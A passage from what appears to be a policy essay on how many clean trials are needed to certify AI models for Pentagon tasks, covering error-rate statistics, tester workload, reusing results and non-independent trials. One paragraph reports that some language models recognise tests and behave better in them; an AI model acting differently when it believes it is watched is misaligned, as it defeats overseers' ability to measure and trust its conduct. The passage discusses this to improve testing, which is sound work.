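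AI has some advantages over the earlier technologies, including faster testing. A fleet could hold one or two large exercises a year, but a computer can run thousands of trials in a night and repeat them exactly. Supporters of rapid adoption could emphasise this more, because such testing would let the Pentagon move quickly and still know what it was fielding.

### How many trials would be enough?

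The airmen's bomb formula also shows how much a clean test run proves. If *p* is now the share of cases in which a model makes a serious error, testers can find the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials by setting the chance of such a run at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p* the solution is close to

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This is why a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 100 a day under the 30-day rule.

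A single failure in those trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000, and testers would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back down to 1 in 1,000. Even a model that errs once in 2,000 cases, half the rate the standard allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. The standard is also not very strict, since at 1 error in 1,000, a campaign with 13,000 targets and one recommendation for each would contain about 13 errors.

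The work is still manageable for one model and one task. If an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each answer, 3,000 trials take 750 hours, or about five people working full-time for a month. But Kane and Chaudhry report that in May the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each releases a new model every four months, testers will receive two models a month and need ten experts for that one task. The division that promotes Responsible AI had three people in February.

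| What testers want to show | Clean trials | Trials a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 error in 100, one task | 300 | 10 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000, one task | 3,000 | 100 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 on each of ten tasks | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000, one task | 30,000 | 1,000 |

At present testers usually have more than 30 days. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) finds that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil only on 31 August, although Hegseth had announced the plan for Grok in January. This authorisation checks whether software is secure, not whether its answers are right, so testers could check the answers during the same months without adding delay. If the Pentagon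 speeds up authorisation, as it wants to, testing could become the slowest step.

#### Reusing tests and limiting tasks

Testers could give a new model some credit for its predecessor's results. Suppose the old model completed 6,000 clean trials, and testers decide that each counts for a quarter of a new one. The old trials would then count as 1,500, and the new model would need only another 1,500, or 50 a day. The right discount depends on how similar the two models are, and testers can't determine it from a release announcement. Running both models on the same cases would help, because if their outputs often differed, the old results should count for little.

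The services could also share results. Courtney points out that one service does not automatically accept another's certification, even for very similar uses. If the Army, Navy and Air Force want the same model for the same task, each could run 1,000 trials (about 33 a day) instead of 3,000. They would first have to agree on what counts as an error. Reusing the test questions is riskier because they can leak into a later model's training data and make a good score meaningless.

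Limiting what a model may do often saves more work. A model approved only to summarise maintenance reports needs testing only on maintenance reports, and a standard of 1 error in 100 might be enough. The Pentagon's guidebook already supports certification by task. However, the force gives up some of the flexibility that makes these models attractive, and it has to stop users from trying an approved tool on untested tasks.

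#### When the trials are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the cases the model will face in use. Three thousand images from one flight over a desert are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. An enemy makes this worse by choosing the cases. Once he finds a disguise that works, he will use it every time, and an error rate measured on ordinary targets will not account for it. A large number of routine trials therefore cannot replace testing against an opposing force that is free to choose its own tactics.

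Some recent language models also recognise tests. Their developers have found that a model's written reasoning may include the observation that a scenario looks artificial, and that the model may then behave better than it would otherwise. Earlier forces never had this problem with equipment, since a Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep whether or not an inspector was watching. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise them all. A model could also mistake a real emergency for an exercise and disregard the consequences.

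Testers can make trials harder for a model to recognise by building them from real messages and images, including their gaps and spelling mistakes. They can also run a new model silently alongside the staff for a few weeks, with no power to act, and compare its recommendations with what the staff decided and what later proved true. If it makes many more errors there than in the formal trials, the trials were probably too easy or too recognisable.
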